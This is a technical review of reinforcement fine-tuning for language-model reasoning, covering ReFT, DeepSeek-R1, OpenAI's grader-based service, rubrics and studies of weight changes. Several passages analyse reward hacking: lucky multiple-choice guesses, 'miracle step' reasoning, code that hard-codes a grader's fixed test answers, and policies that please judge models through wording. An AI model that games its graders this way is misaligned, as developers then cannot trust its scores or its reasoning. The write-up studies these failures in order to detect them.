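ReFT did not have the highest score in two of the twelve comparisons, both with Galactica. On SVAMP, with solutions written as programs, it trailed online self-training by half a point, or five questions, which could easily be chance. On MathQA, with solutions written in words, it solved one more question than SFT and 42 fewer than offline self-training. Luong and colleagues attributed the MathQA result to the multiple-choice format.

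The method also helped very small models. Codegen-350M, with about a twentieth of CodeLLAMA's weights, rose from 20.4% to 28.4% on GSM8K, and two other small models gained three and six points. All three needed a longer warm-up of 10 to 40 epochs.

ReFT's advantage shrinks when the models can make many attempts at each question. Luong and colleagues sampled 100 programs per question and used a separately trained reward model to choose one. This raised the SFT model to 77.0%, above ReFT's 75.28% with a single attempt, and the ReFT model to 81.2%, so ReFT's lead fell from 11.6 points to 4.2. A single ReFT attempt takes much less computation, but a developer who can run 100 samples and a reranker has less to gain from ReFT.

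These scores date from early 2024. Luong and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo at 78.0% with programs and GPT-4 at 97.0%, so the strongest model of the time was already close to the maximum score on GSM8K. The comparison between training methods on the same questions is now more useful than the scores themselves.

### The ablations and the KL penalty

To find out which parts of ReFT mattered, Luong and colleagues removed or changed one at a time, using CodeLLAMA on GSM8K with programs.

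| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full ReFT | 75.28% |
| No partial reward for a wrong number | 74.40% |
| Separate value model | 75.15% |
| No KL penalty (β = 0) | 0% |

The partial reward raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, or about 12 questions. Training with a separate value model was faster at first but ended at about the same accuracy and used twice the computation and memory. Without the KL penalty, the policy collapsed and solved none of the questions.

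The policy probably drifted until its output no longer contained usable programs. From then on, every reward would be 0. Once the value model had learned to predict 0, the advantages would also be 0, and no update would lead the policy back. The penalty keeps the policy near a model that can still write working programs. Luong and colleagues compared only β = 0 and β = 0.01, so the result doesn't show how small the penalty can safely be.

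A related method did not collapse without the penalty. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the model start many of its attempts partway through a correct solution, which left fewer steps to get right. With Llama 2 on GSM8K, using solutions written in words, the method scored 50.5% at β = 0.05, 46.6% at β = 0 and 44.1% at β = 0.1. Xi and colleagues suggest that the shorter attempts prevented the collapse by making rewards easier to obtain. The cause isn't certain, because their base model and type of solution also differed from those in the ReFT ablation.

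The partial reward mattered more in the ReFT experiments. Accuracy was 44.6% without it, 45.9% at 0.1, 50.5% at 0.2 and 45.4% at 0.3. The ReFT paper suggests that a large partial reward may lead the model to write any number rather than the correct one.

The same paper comes closest to repeating the ReFT experiment, although two of its researchers also worked on ReFT. Before testing their own method, Xi and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning after an SFT warm-up, for 50 epochs instead of 300. When the models wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems, CodeLLAMA's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.7%, and Galactica's from 57.1% to 66.1%. With natural-language reasoning, Llama 2 gained three points on GSM8K but lost one on SVAMP. Reinforcement learning therefore improved on SFT again with programs, though by somewhat less than in the ReFT experiment, and the improvement was less reliable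 in natural language.

### PPO or self-training

Luong and colleagues concluded from the self-training results that fresh sampling and learning from wrong answers both matter. The comparison with online self-training only partly supports this. That baseline ignored wrong answers, but it also lacked a KL penalty and kept imitating the original solutions, and any of these differences could have lowered its performance.

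The ReFT paper also tested DPO and IPO, a similar method, on pairs of solutions from the warm-up checkpoint. In early tests on GSM8K, both did about as well as offline self-training. Many questions made poor training pairs because the model always got the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong.

Two months after ReFT, a team mostly at Meta found the opposite ranking. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with expert iteration, a repeated form of offline self-training. In each round, they sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. After two rounds of expert iteration, Llama-2-7B solved 48% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44% after PPO and 41% after SFT. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 53%, 51% and 48%, respectively.

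The set-ups differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Havrilla and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and their PPO runs lasted 4,000 steps with batches of 256 solutions. Judging by the published batch sizes, that is about a quarter as much training as in ReFT's GSM8K run. In the ReFT paper, offline self-training had only one round of sampling, with at most ten solutions per question. PPO may need long training to outperform a well-run self-training baseline.

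*Echo Chamber* (2025) supports ReFT. It reports that expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO on GSM8K for models of 150 million and one billion parameters, even with a similar number of training samples. One of the models reached 60% after PPO but remained below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Together, the papers provide stronger evidence that ReFT outperforms SFT than that it outperforms self-training.

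### The rhombus question

On multiple-choice questions, a model can earn the full reward without solving the problem. Luong and colleagues give an example from MathQA that asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 cm and 22 cm. The options are 277, 266, 198, 288 and 212. The area is half the product of the diagonals, 396 / 2 = 198, so the correct answer is option C.

The model stated the right formula but multiplied 18 by 22 to get 344, then halved that to get 172. None of the options is 172, but the model answered C and received a reward of 1. C is the closest option to 172, so this may not have been a blind guess. In the four-token example, this solution would get the same positive advantages as a correct one. PPO would then make the wrong product more likely, along with everything else in the response.

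Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, give a formula for how often this happens. When the reasoning is wrong, the probability of choosing the right option anyway is

(1 − w) · s + w / n

Here n is the number of options, w is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to favour the right option despite its faulty reasoning, which is high when the wrong options are easy to rule out. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of its attempts and always chooses the right letter when it does. If it guesses at random among five options on the rest, it guesses correctly on 12% of all attempts, and 23% of its rewarded solutions are faulty. If w and s are both 0.5, the faulty share rises to 34%.

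Luong and colleagues also trained on a version of MathQA without options, where the model had to produce the number.

| Training on MathQA without options, in words | Galactica | CodeLLAMA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.08% | 37.32% |
| Offline self-training | 44.23% | 41.24% |
| Online self-training | 43.78% | 38.06% |
| ReFT | 45.23% | 42.24% |

Without the answer options, ReFT came first with both models. For Galactica, its lead over SFT grew from almost nothing to five points, as one would expect if lucky guesses had been earning rewards for wrong reasoning. For CodeLLAMA, the lead was four points with the options and five without them, so the multiple-choice format seems to have done little harm. The one-point lead over offline self-training is too small to mean much on 1,605 questions.

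Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions has since become a common precaution. *FEVO* (2025) describes a pipeline that rewrites multiple-choice finance questions as open-ended ones, sometimes turning one question into several. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either rewrote multiple-choice questions or dropped them.

Guo and colleagues prefer to keep the options and improve the wrong ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two-option questions and tested it on questions with ten. It scored 49.4% when they used the weakest available wrong option in training, 52.4% when they picked one at random and 53.2% when they used the strongest. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%. Avoiding obviously wrong options helped much more than finding the hardest ones. Training on ten options raised the scores to 58.6% for Llama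 and 50.1% for Qwen, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the match with the test format.

### Faulty reasoning without answer options

Open answers make lucky guesses rare, but they don't guarantee sound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards only for the final answer. The model worked on competition problems whose answers could be, for example, any integer from 0 to 999 or a formula. Annotators found many correct answers with unsound solutions. The most common fault was skipping a necessary condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out that x is 0. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after steps that didn't lead to it, which the researchers call a miracle step.

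The model may have memorized some of these answers. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems with miracle steps, the figure was 83%. Training that checks only the answer rewards recall as well as calculation.

Stronger models made the same kind of mistake. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had solved only by unsound reasoning. On these, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because they chose the problems to expose this fault, the rates on ordinary problems should be lower. Both models date from 2025.

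None of this proves that answer-only rewards cause the faulty reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers that explanation as a conjecture and leaves the controlled training experiment to future work. It argues that guessing an answer and then checking it always has a higher expected reward than giving up, and that the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. ReFT's partial reward further encourages guessing, because even a wrong number earns 0.1.

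### RLHF and ReFT compared

RLHF and ReFT can use the same PPO update, so most of their differences come from the reward.

| | RLHF | ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward source | A model that predicts people's preferences | A comparison with the known final answer |
| Data | Prompts and human comparisons, plus example responses for SFT | Questions with known answers, plus worked solutions for the warm-up |
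| Models needed for PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model and value model | Policy with an added value layer, and reference model |
| Suitable tasks | Conversation, summaries, advice and other work that people have to judge | Maths and other problems with a short answer that a program can check |
| Typical failure | Padded, flattering or persuasive responses that the reward model overrates | Correct answers from faulty reasoning, memory or lucky guesses |

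ReFT saves memory partly because it has no reward model and partly because the value layer shares the policy's weights. RLHF could share weights this way too. ReFT also avoids the cost of human comparisons, but it needs worked solutions. *OpenRFT* (2024) reports that ReFT could not be applied directly to training data with answers but no reasoning steps. In that setting, developers usually start from a model that can already reason.

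The two failures also call for different checks. A team running RLHF can compare the reward with fresh human judgements, as in the monitoring example above. In a ReFT run, accuracy on unused questions will reveal a policy that has merely memorised the training answers, but it still counts a letter that is correct by luck. Someone has to read a sample of the solutions with correct answers to find out how many are sound.

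Luong and colleagues' aim is to outperform SFT, which they explicitly distinguish from the earlier use of PPO to align models with human preferences. Their only evidence from human judges is a small test on 50 GSM8K questions that the SFT model, the warm-up checkpoint and the ReFT model had all answered correctly with programs. Four annotators, who didn't know which model had written which program, scored every program, giving up to one point each for logic, sensible variable names and compactness.

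| Criterion | Warm-up checkpoint | SFT | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Variable names | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Compactness | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Total out of 3 | 2.920 | 2.967 | 2.982 |

The difference of 0.015 between ReFT and SFT is negligible on 50 questions. Each annotator scored a different part of the sample, so the scores don't show how much the annotators would have agreed. The test does suggest that ReFT did not make CodeLLAMA's correct programs harder to follow. It provides no evidence about tone, helpfulness or how well the model explains a solution to someone who is stuck.

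## Reinforced fine-tuning with graders and rubrics

ReFT needed a value model, a warm-up on worked solutions, and questions with one correct answer. GRPO made the value model unnecessary by comparing several responses to the same question. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that a strong base model could be trained without the warm-up. Developers have also replaced the answer check with graders that can score code, explanations and the tone of a reply.

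### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program gave equally weighted rewards for answering correctly and for following this format. It checked maths answers against the known result and ran code on a set of tests.

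Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, that comes to about 5.3 million responses, more than twice the estimate for ReFT's GSM8K run. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, including a jump after update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

The ReFT policy had collapsed without a KL penalty. DeepSeek kept a penalty but set its coefficient to 0.001, a fiftieth of ReFT's value for solutions written in words. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed changes to the policy but didn't keep it close to the original model.

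R1-Zero could start without a warm-up because its base model already solved some problems. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question, 16 attempts include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to 15%. When all 16 attempts are wrong, they give GRPO no signal about correctness.

The model may still have seen worked solutions during pre-training, even though it skipped SFT. DeepSeek says the pre-training data contained a great deal of maths and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

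### What happened when DeepSeek restored the warm-up

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its training had also covered only reasoning tasks, so it was weaker at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language, produced Dev2.
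3. SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, including selected model outputs, produced Dev3.
4. Reinforcement learning on both kinds of task, with rewards for helpfulness and safety near the end, produced R1.

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives results for every stage. The table shows some of them, in percent. CNMO is a Chinese maths competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

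| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the lower reasoning scores to the small size of the warm-up dataset. However, R1-Zero had finished its training and Dev1 had only been through the warm-up, so this comparison can't show whether a warm-up makes later reinforcement learning less effective.

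Comparing R1-Zero with Dev2 is fairer, since both had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning. R1-Zero still scored 4 points higher on AIME, 5 on GPQA Diamond and 14 on CNMO. The warm-up and the language reward may each have caused some of that gap; DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced performance. The final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. For a model that people will talk to, the improvement in following instructions is probably worth the lower scores.

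The last stage was close to RLHF, with a language model in place of the human labellers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses. It trained a helpfulness reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

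These rewards applied only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The stage raised the Arena-Hard score from 75.6% to 92.3%. But DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of whether people would prefer the new responses.

### When a warm-up helps

Later evidence suggests that weaker models benefit most from a warm-up. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using SFT, GRPO, or SFT followed by GRPO. They also tested DAPO, a GRPO variant that has no KL penalty and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The scores are average accuracies on four visual maths benchmarks.

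| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | Gain from warm-up, GRPO | Gain from warm-up, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The strongest model gained little or nothing from the warm-up. Yu and colleagues explain that without a warm-up, weak models give mostly wrong answers, so reinforcement learning has few correct ones to learn from.

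They also report that SFT on 2,000 examples matched or beat reinforcement learning on 20,000. The comparison favours SFT because larger Qwen models wrote the reasoning in its examples. A developer with good worked solutions and a weak model should start with SFT. With a strong model, the main reasons to start with SFT are to make the reasoning readable and the format consistent.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

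OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service lets customers apply this kind of training to their own tasks. The customer uploads a text file in which each line is one example, containing a prompt and any reference values the grader needs, such as the correct label. The file can hold up to 50,000 examples, but OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred.

Besides exact matches and model graders, the service offers text-similarity scores and can run the customer's own Python code. A formula can combine several graders. In OpenAI's worked example, o4-mini answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. It must give a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The total score is

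0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

The label scores 1 if it exactly matches the right one and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, using written descriptions of five levels and some scored examples. For example, one question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy only mentions encryption for stored data, so the right label is "needs review". If the model answers "yes" and claims that the company encrypts both, the label gets 0 and the explanation gets 0.5, for an overall score of 0.25.

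OpenAI advises customers to make their tasks hard to guess, but this example doesn't fully follow that advice. A model that guesses the right label and adds a vague explanation that scores 0.25 gets 0.625 in total, while a model that gives a perfect explanation with the wrong label gets only 0.5. Giving the explanation more weight would reduce the reward for guessing, but would also make the result depend more on GPT-4o's judgement.

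OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends the service for writing code, extracting facts and applying complicated rules. It advises customers to choose tasks on which experts agree and to use scores that rise gradually with quality. A gradual score can distinguish between imperfect answers, whereas a pass/fail check gives them all 0.

VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* relays the following results from OpenAI's customers:

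| Customer | Task | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | 39% |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points |
| Harvey | Finding passages that support legal claims | 20% in F1 |
| Runloop | Writing code that calls an API | 12% |

F1 is high only if the model finds most of the relevant passages and includes few irrelevant ones. The percentages are hard to compare without their starting points, since a 20% relative improvement could take a score from 0.50 to 0.60 or from 0.75 to 0.90. OpenAI also chose which customers to feature, so these results are a poor guide to what a typical customer could expect.

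Cost was a serious drawback. TensorZero's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* puts the price at $100 per hour of training, which made TensorZero's jobs 100 to 700 times as expensive as SFT. The company, which makes software for language-model applications, tested RFT on data extraction, coding and customer service, and called the results "complicated". A sample log in OpenAI's guide shows one of a job's 20 steps taking about 12 minutes. If the others took as long, the job would take four hours and cost around $400, plus the charge for running the model that grades the answers.

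The service is still available in early October 2026, but since 2 July OpenAI has let organisations start jobs only if they have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. When OpenAI shuts down o4-mini on 23 October, customers will also lose access to the versions they have fine-tuned from it, so a model trained today would work for about two weeks.

Microsoft's version, which supported o4-mini in May 2026, pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or pay to continue.

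### Turning preferences into a rubric

DeepSeek's language reward shows how a program can check a simple preference. The reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, so if the target is English, 180 English words out of 200 give a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek kept the reward even though it slightly reduced performance, because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

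A rubric combines several checks of this kind. Suppose a customer writes that a £30 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The company's policy is to refund the full price within five working days and let the customer keep the kettle. It might score replies like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | One third each for correctly stating the refund, the five days and that the customer can keep the kettle |
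| Tone | 0.3 | A judge model gives 1 for an apology that mentions the broken kettle, 0.5 for a polite but impersonal reply, and 0 for a rude one |
| Length | 0.2 | A program gives 1 for up to 80 words, falling steadily to 0 at 160 |

Reply A is "We have refunded £30 to your card, and it should arrive within five working days. You don't need to return the kettle." Reply B takes 120 words to apologise warmly for the broken kettle and explain that the refund should arrive within five working days, but it doesn't mention whether the customer should return the kettle.

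| | Accuracy | Tone | Length | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.85 |
| Reply B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.73 |

Reply A wins because the company gave accuracy the most weight. If the weights for accuracy and tone were swapped, B would win by 0.80 to 0.75. With length still weighted at 0.2, A wins whenever accuracy is weighted above 0.36. The company has to decide how much warmth makes up for a missing fact, whereas in RLHF the labellers settle such questions through their choices, without anyone writing down the answer.

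A weighted total can also reward replies that no customer should receive. Suppose reply C is short and warm but falsely promises the money by tomorrow. It gets the other two facts right, so its total is 0.33 + 0.30 + 0.20, or 0.83, well above B's. If these three replies form a GRPO group, their advantages are +0.86 for A, −1.40 for B and +0.54 for C, so training would make C's false promise more likely.

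A better rule would give 0 to any reply with a false statement, whatever its tone and length. C's advantage would then be −1.40 and B's +0.55, while A's would stay at +0.86. Requirements such as honesty and safety often work better as conditions like this than as items in a sum.

### Rubrics compared with reward models

A rubric is easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model. If replies become too long, the company can change the length rule without collecting new comparisons. Programs can also check some criteria more reliably than a learned score, as RewardBench 2 showed for precise instructions.

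A reward model can learn preferences that people recognise but can't describe. Someone may find reply B's apology insincere without being able to write a rule that separates sincere apologies from insincere ones. A rubric leaves out anything its author didn't think of, and each new kind of request may need its own criteria. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek created SFT data with human annotation and ran only a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning.

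A company could also combine the two approaches by having people compare pairs of replies, then fitting the rubric's weights to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model. This would take far fewer comparisons than training a full reward model, because it would estimate three weights instead of billions. The rubric would still miss anything outside its three criteria.

Rubrics don't prevent overoptimization, as the *Rubric Dropout* runs described earlier showed. A policy can learn to satisfy each written criterion without improving the response.

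### How graders fail

Tests for code are easy to exploit if they cover too few cases. Suppose a function should sort any list of numbers, but the grader always tries the same three lists. A program that returns stored answers for those lists gets full marks without sorting anything. Generating new lists for every attempt makes this shortcut much harder. The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used for programming had a similar weakness.

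A judge model may respond to an answer's wording as well as its content. In OpenAI's security example, an answer about data-protection rules gets 1.0 if it mentions the documents in the company's Security Portal and 0.75 if it doesn't. A policy might learn to mention the portal in every answer, and the judge might reward the mention even when it is irrelevant.

OpenAI recommends running a range of answers through the judge before training to check that its scores are stable and match people's preferences. Developers can also rewrite a wrong answer in a more confident tone and score it again. If the score rises, training will probably make the policy sound more confident.

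The total score can rise while the score on one criterion falls. In the customer-service example, if average accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.60 while tone rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and length from 0.50 to 0.65, the total would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. OpenAI's service reports a separate score for each grader, which would reveal the decline in accuracy. But it keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, which the same graders calculate. If the policy has learned to exploit a grader, these may be the checkpoints that exploit it most, so customers need a separate test to choose between them.

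Rewards can also rise without any improvement on new questions. When Yu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 examples, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on the We-Math benchmark fell. They call these "deceptive rewards". Only a tenth of the reward was for format, so better formatting could explain a rise of at most 0.1. The model may have memorised answers to the training questions or learned shortcuts that didn't work on the benchmark.

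A benchmark score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the grader. If the benchmark's questions were in the pre-training data, the model may already have memorised many of the answers, and training may simply make it more likely to state them. Developers can check for this by training a second copy with random rewards, which provide no information about which answers are correct. If the second copy improves nearly as much as the first, the grader probably contributed little to the gain. Developers can also test the model on questions written after its pre-training, since it can't have memorised their answers.

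## What reinforcement learning changes in a model

Benchmark scores measure a model's output, but researchers can also examine how training changes its weights. Several teams have compared the individual weights of public models before and after training. Other researchers have studied what a model could already do before reinforcement learning if it had enough attempts. These results help to decide when training is worthwhile.

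### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. They counted a weight as unchanged if training had moved it by no more than 0.00001.

| Model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
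| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |

Of these models, the Tülu models are the closest to RLHF because they were trained on preference comparisons. The PPO model was trained on maths, so applying its result to PPO on general human preferences is an extrapolation.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or slightly better, and over 90% of their weights ended within 0.00001 of their values at the end of the first runs. This method saves no computation on its own, because finding out which weights to train requires finishing the full run first.

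The KL penalty had almost no effect on the share of weights that stayed the same (69.8% with it, 68.8% without). The source of the training responses mattered far more. SFT on a model's own correct responses left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left about 7%.

### How much of this is rounding

All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with large gaps between neighbouring values. The next value above 0.015625 is about 0.015747, so a weight stored as 0.015625 has to rise by about 0.00006 before it rounds up. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by about 0.000003. Changing the stored number would take about 20 updates in the same direction.

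Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes add up. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in five kinds of reinforcement learning, with the unchanged weights appearing when software converts the 32-bit copy to bfloat16. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models in 32-bit precision throughout and found that they performed identically but no longer had the unchanged weights.

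The 0.00001 threshold also causes errors, because a weight of 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value, a change of about 0.000008, and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a threshold that scales with the size of the weight. By this measure, 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. The range for reinforcement learning starts much lower than it did with the fixed threshold, but the gap between the two methods is still wide.

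Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small changes to the 32-bit copy would eventually show up if they kept adding up in the same direction. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs had changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines where the visible changes occur.

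The learning rate complicates the comparison with SFT. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower rate to stay stable, and when Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the previously unchanged weights changed too. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from reinforcement learning's smaller steps. The underlying update changes nearly all the weights, mostly by very small amounts, but only a small share of them differ in the bfloat16 file.

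### Low-rank adapters

Developers can also limit the change on purpose. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many. Their product is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so the adapter can change every entry of W, but each row of the change must be a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row.

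The training program needs gradients and optimizer averages only for the adapter, which saves a lot of memory. A server can also keep one copy of the original model and switch between many adapters.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full training on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, even at rank 1. The team searched for the best learning rate in each case, and LoRA's was about ten times that of full training. In SFT, by contrast, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

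Thinking Machines' explanation is that a pass/fail reward contains very little information. Its MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each. If each response provides one bit, the run provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about three million weights. SFT provides information with every token, so it can fill an adapter much sooner. By this argument, the adapter has enough room for what RL teaches, but training may still not find the right values. The argument is also less exact for RLHF, where a reward model's score can carry more than one bit.

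*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an RLHF study in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on LLaMA-7B. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for maths because LLaMA-7B is an old, small model.

A higher adapter rank isn't always safer. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports that training with GRPO reached 73.1% on DeepMath-Hard at rank 64 but 4.7% at rank 128. The failed adapters had concentrated their changes in relatively few directions. Two variants of LoRA stayed stable over a wider range of settings. A developer should therefore test the rank and learning rate together.

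Rank-1 adapters can succeed even though Mukherjee and colleagues found that full training changes each matrix in almost every possible direction. Tiny changes scattered across a matrix make the overall update nearly full rank even if a few directions account for most of the effect, and a rank-1 adapter may reach the same reward through different weight changes. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Their result concerns fine-tuning in general, but it is a reason to test an adapted model on more than its training task.

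### RL's Razor and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the change in a model's output probabilities predicts forgetting much better than the number of changed weights, which is a poor predictor.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra 30% of the time, correctly by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. Many policies would solve it correctly every time. The one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between the two methods, so it uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on examples that all use geometry pushes the model toward 100% geometry, which is equally accurate but much further from the starting model, with a divergence of log 10, or 2.30.

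Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own sampled outputs, so it mostly strengthens correct responses that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues call the resulting bias toward solutions close to the original model "RL's Razor". They prove that, with a pass/fail reward and under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy that diverges least from the original model, even without a KL penalty. As β approaches 0, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the same policy.

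Real training only approximates this. In the example, one policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the ratio of algebra to geometry from 3.0 to about 3.4, because each response's logit moves in proportion to that response's probability. Repeated steps can push the rarer method's probability toward zero, which is one way training reduces variety.

To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use. They used SFT or GRPO, with dozens of settings for each, and then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their old performance, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after training on maths.

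The KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted the loss. It explained 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. In the toy experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. (These figures use the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The usual direction explained 93% in the toy experiment.)

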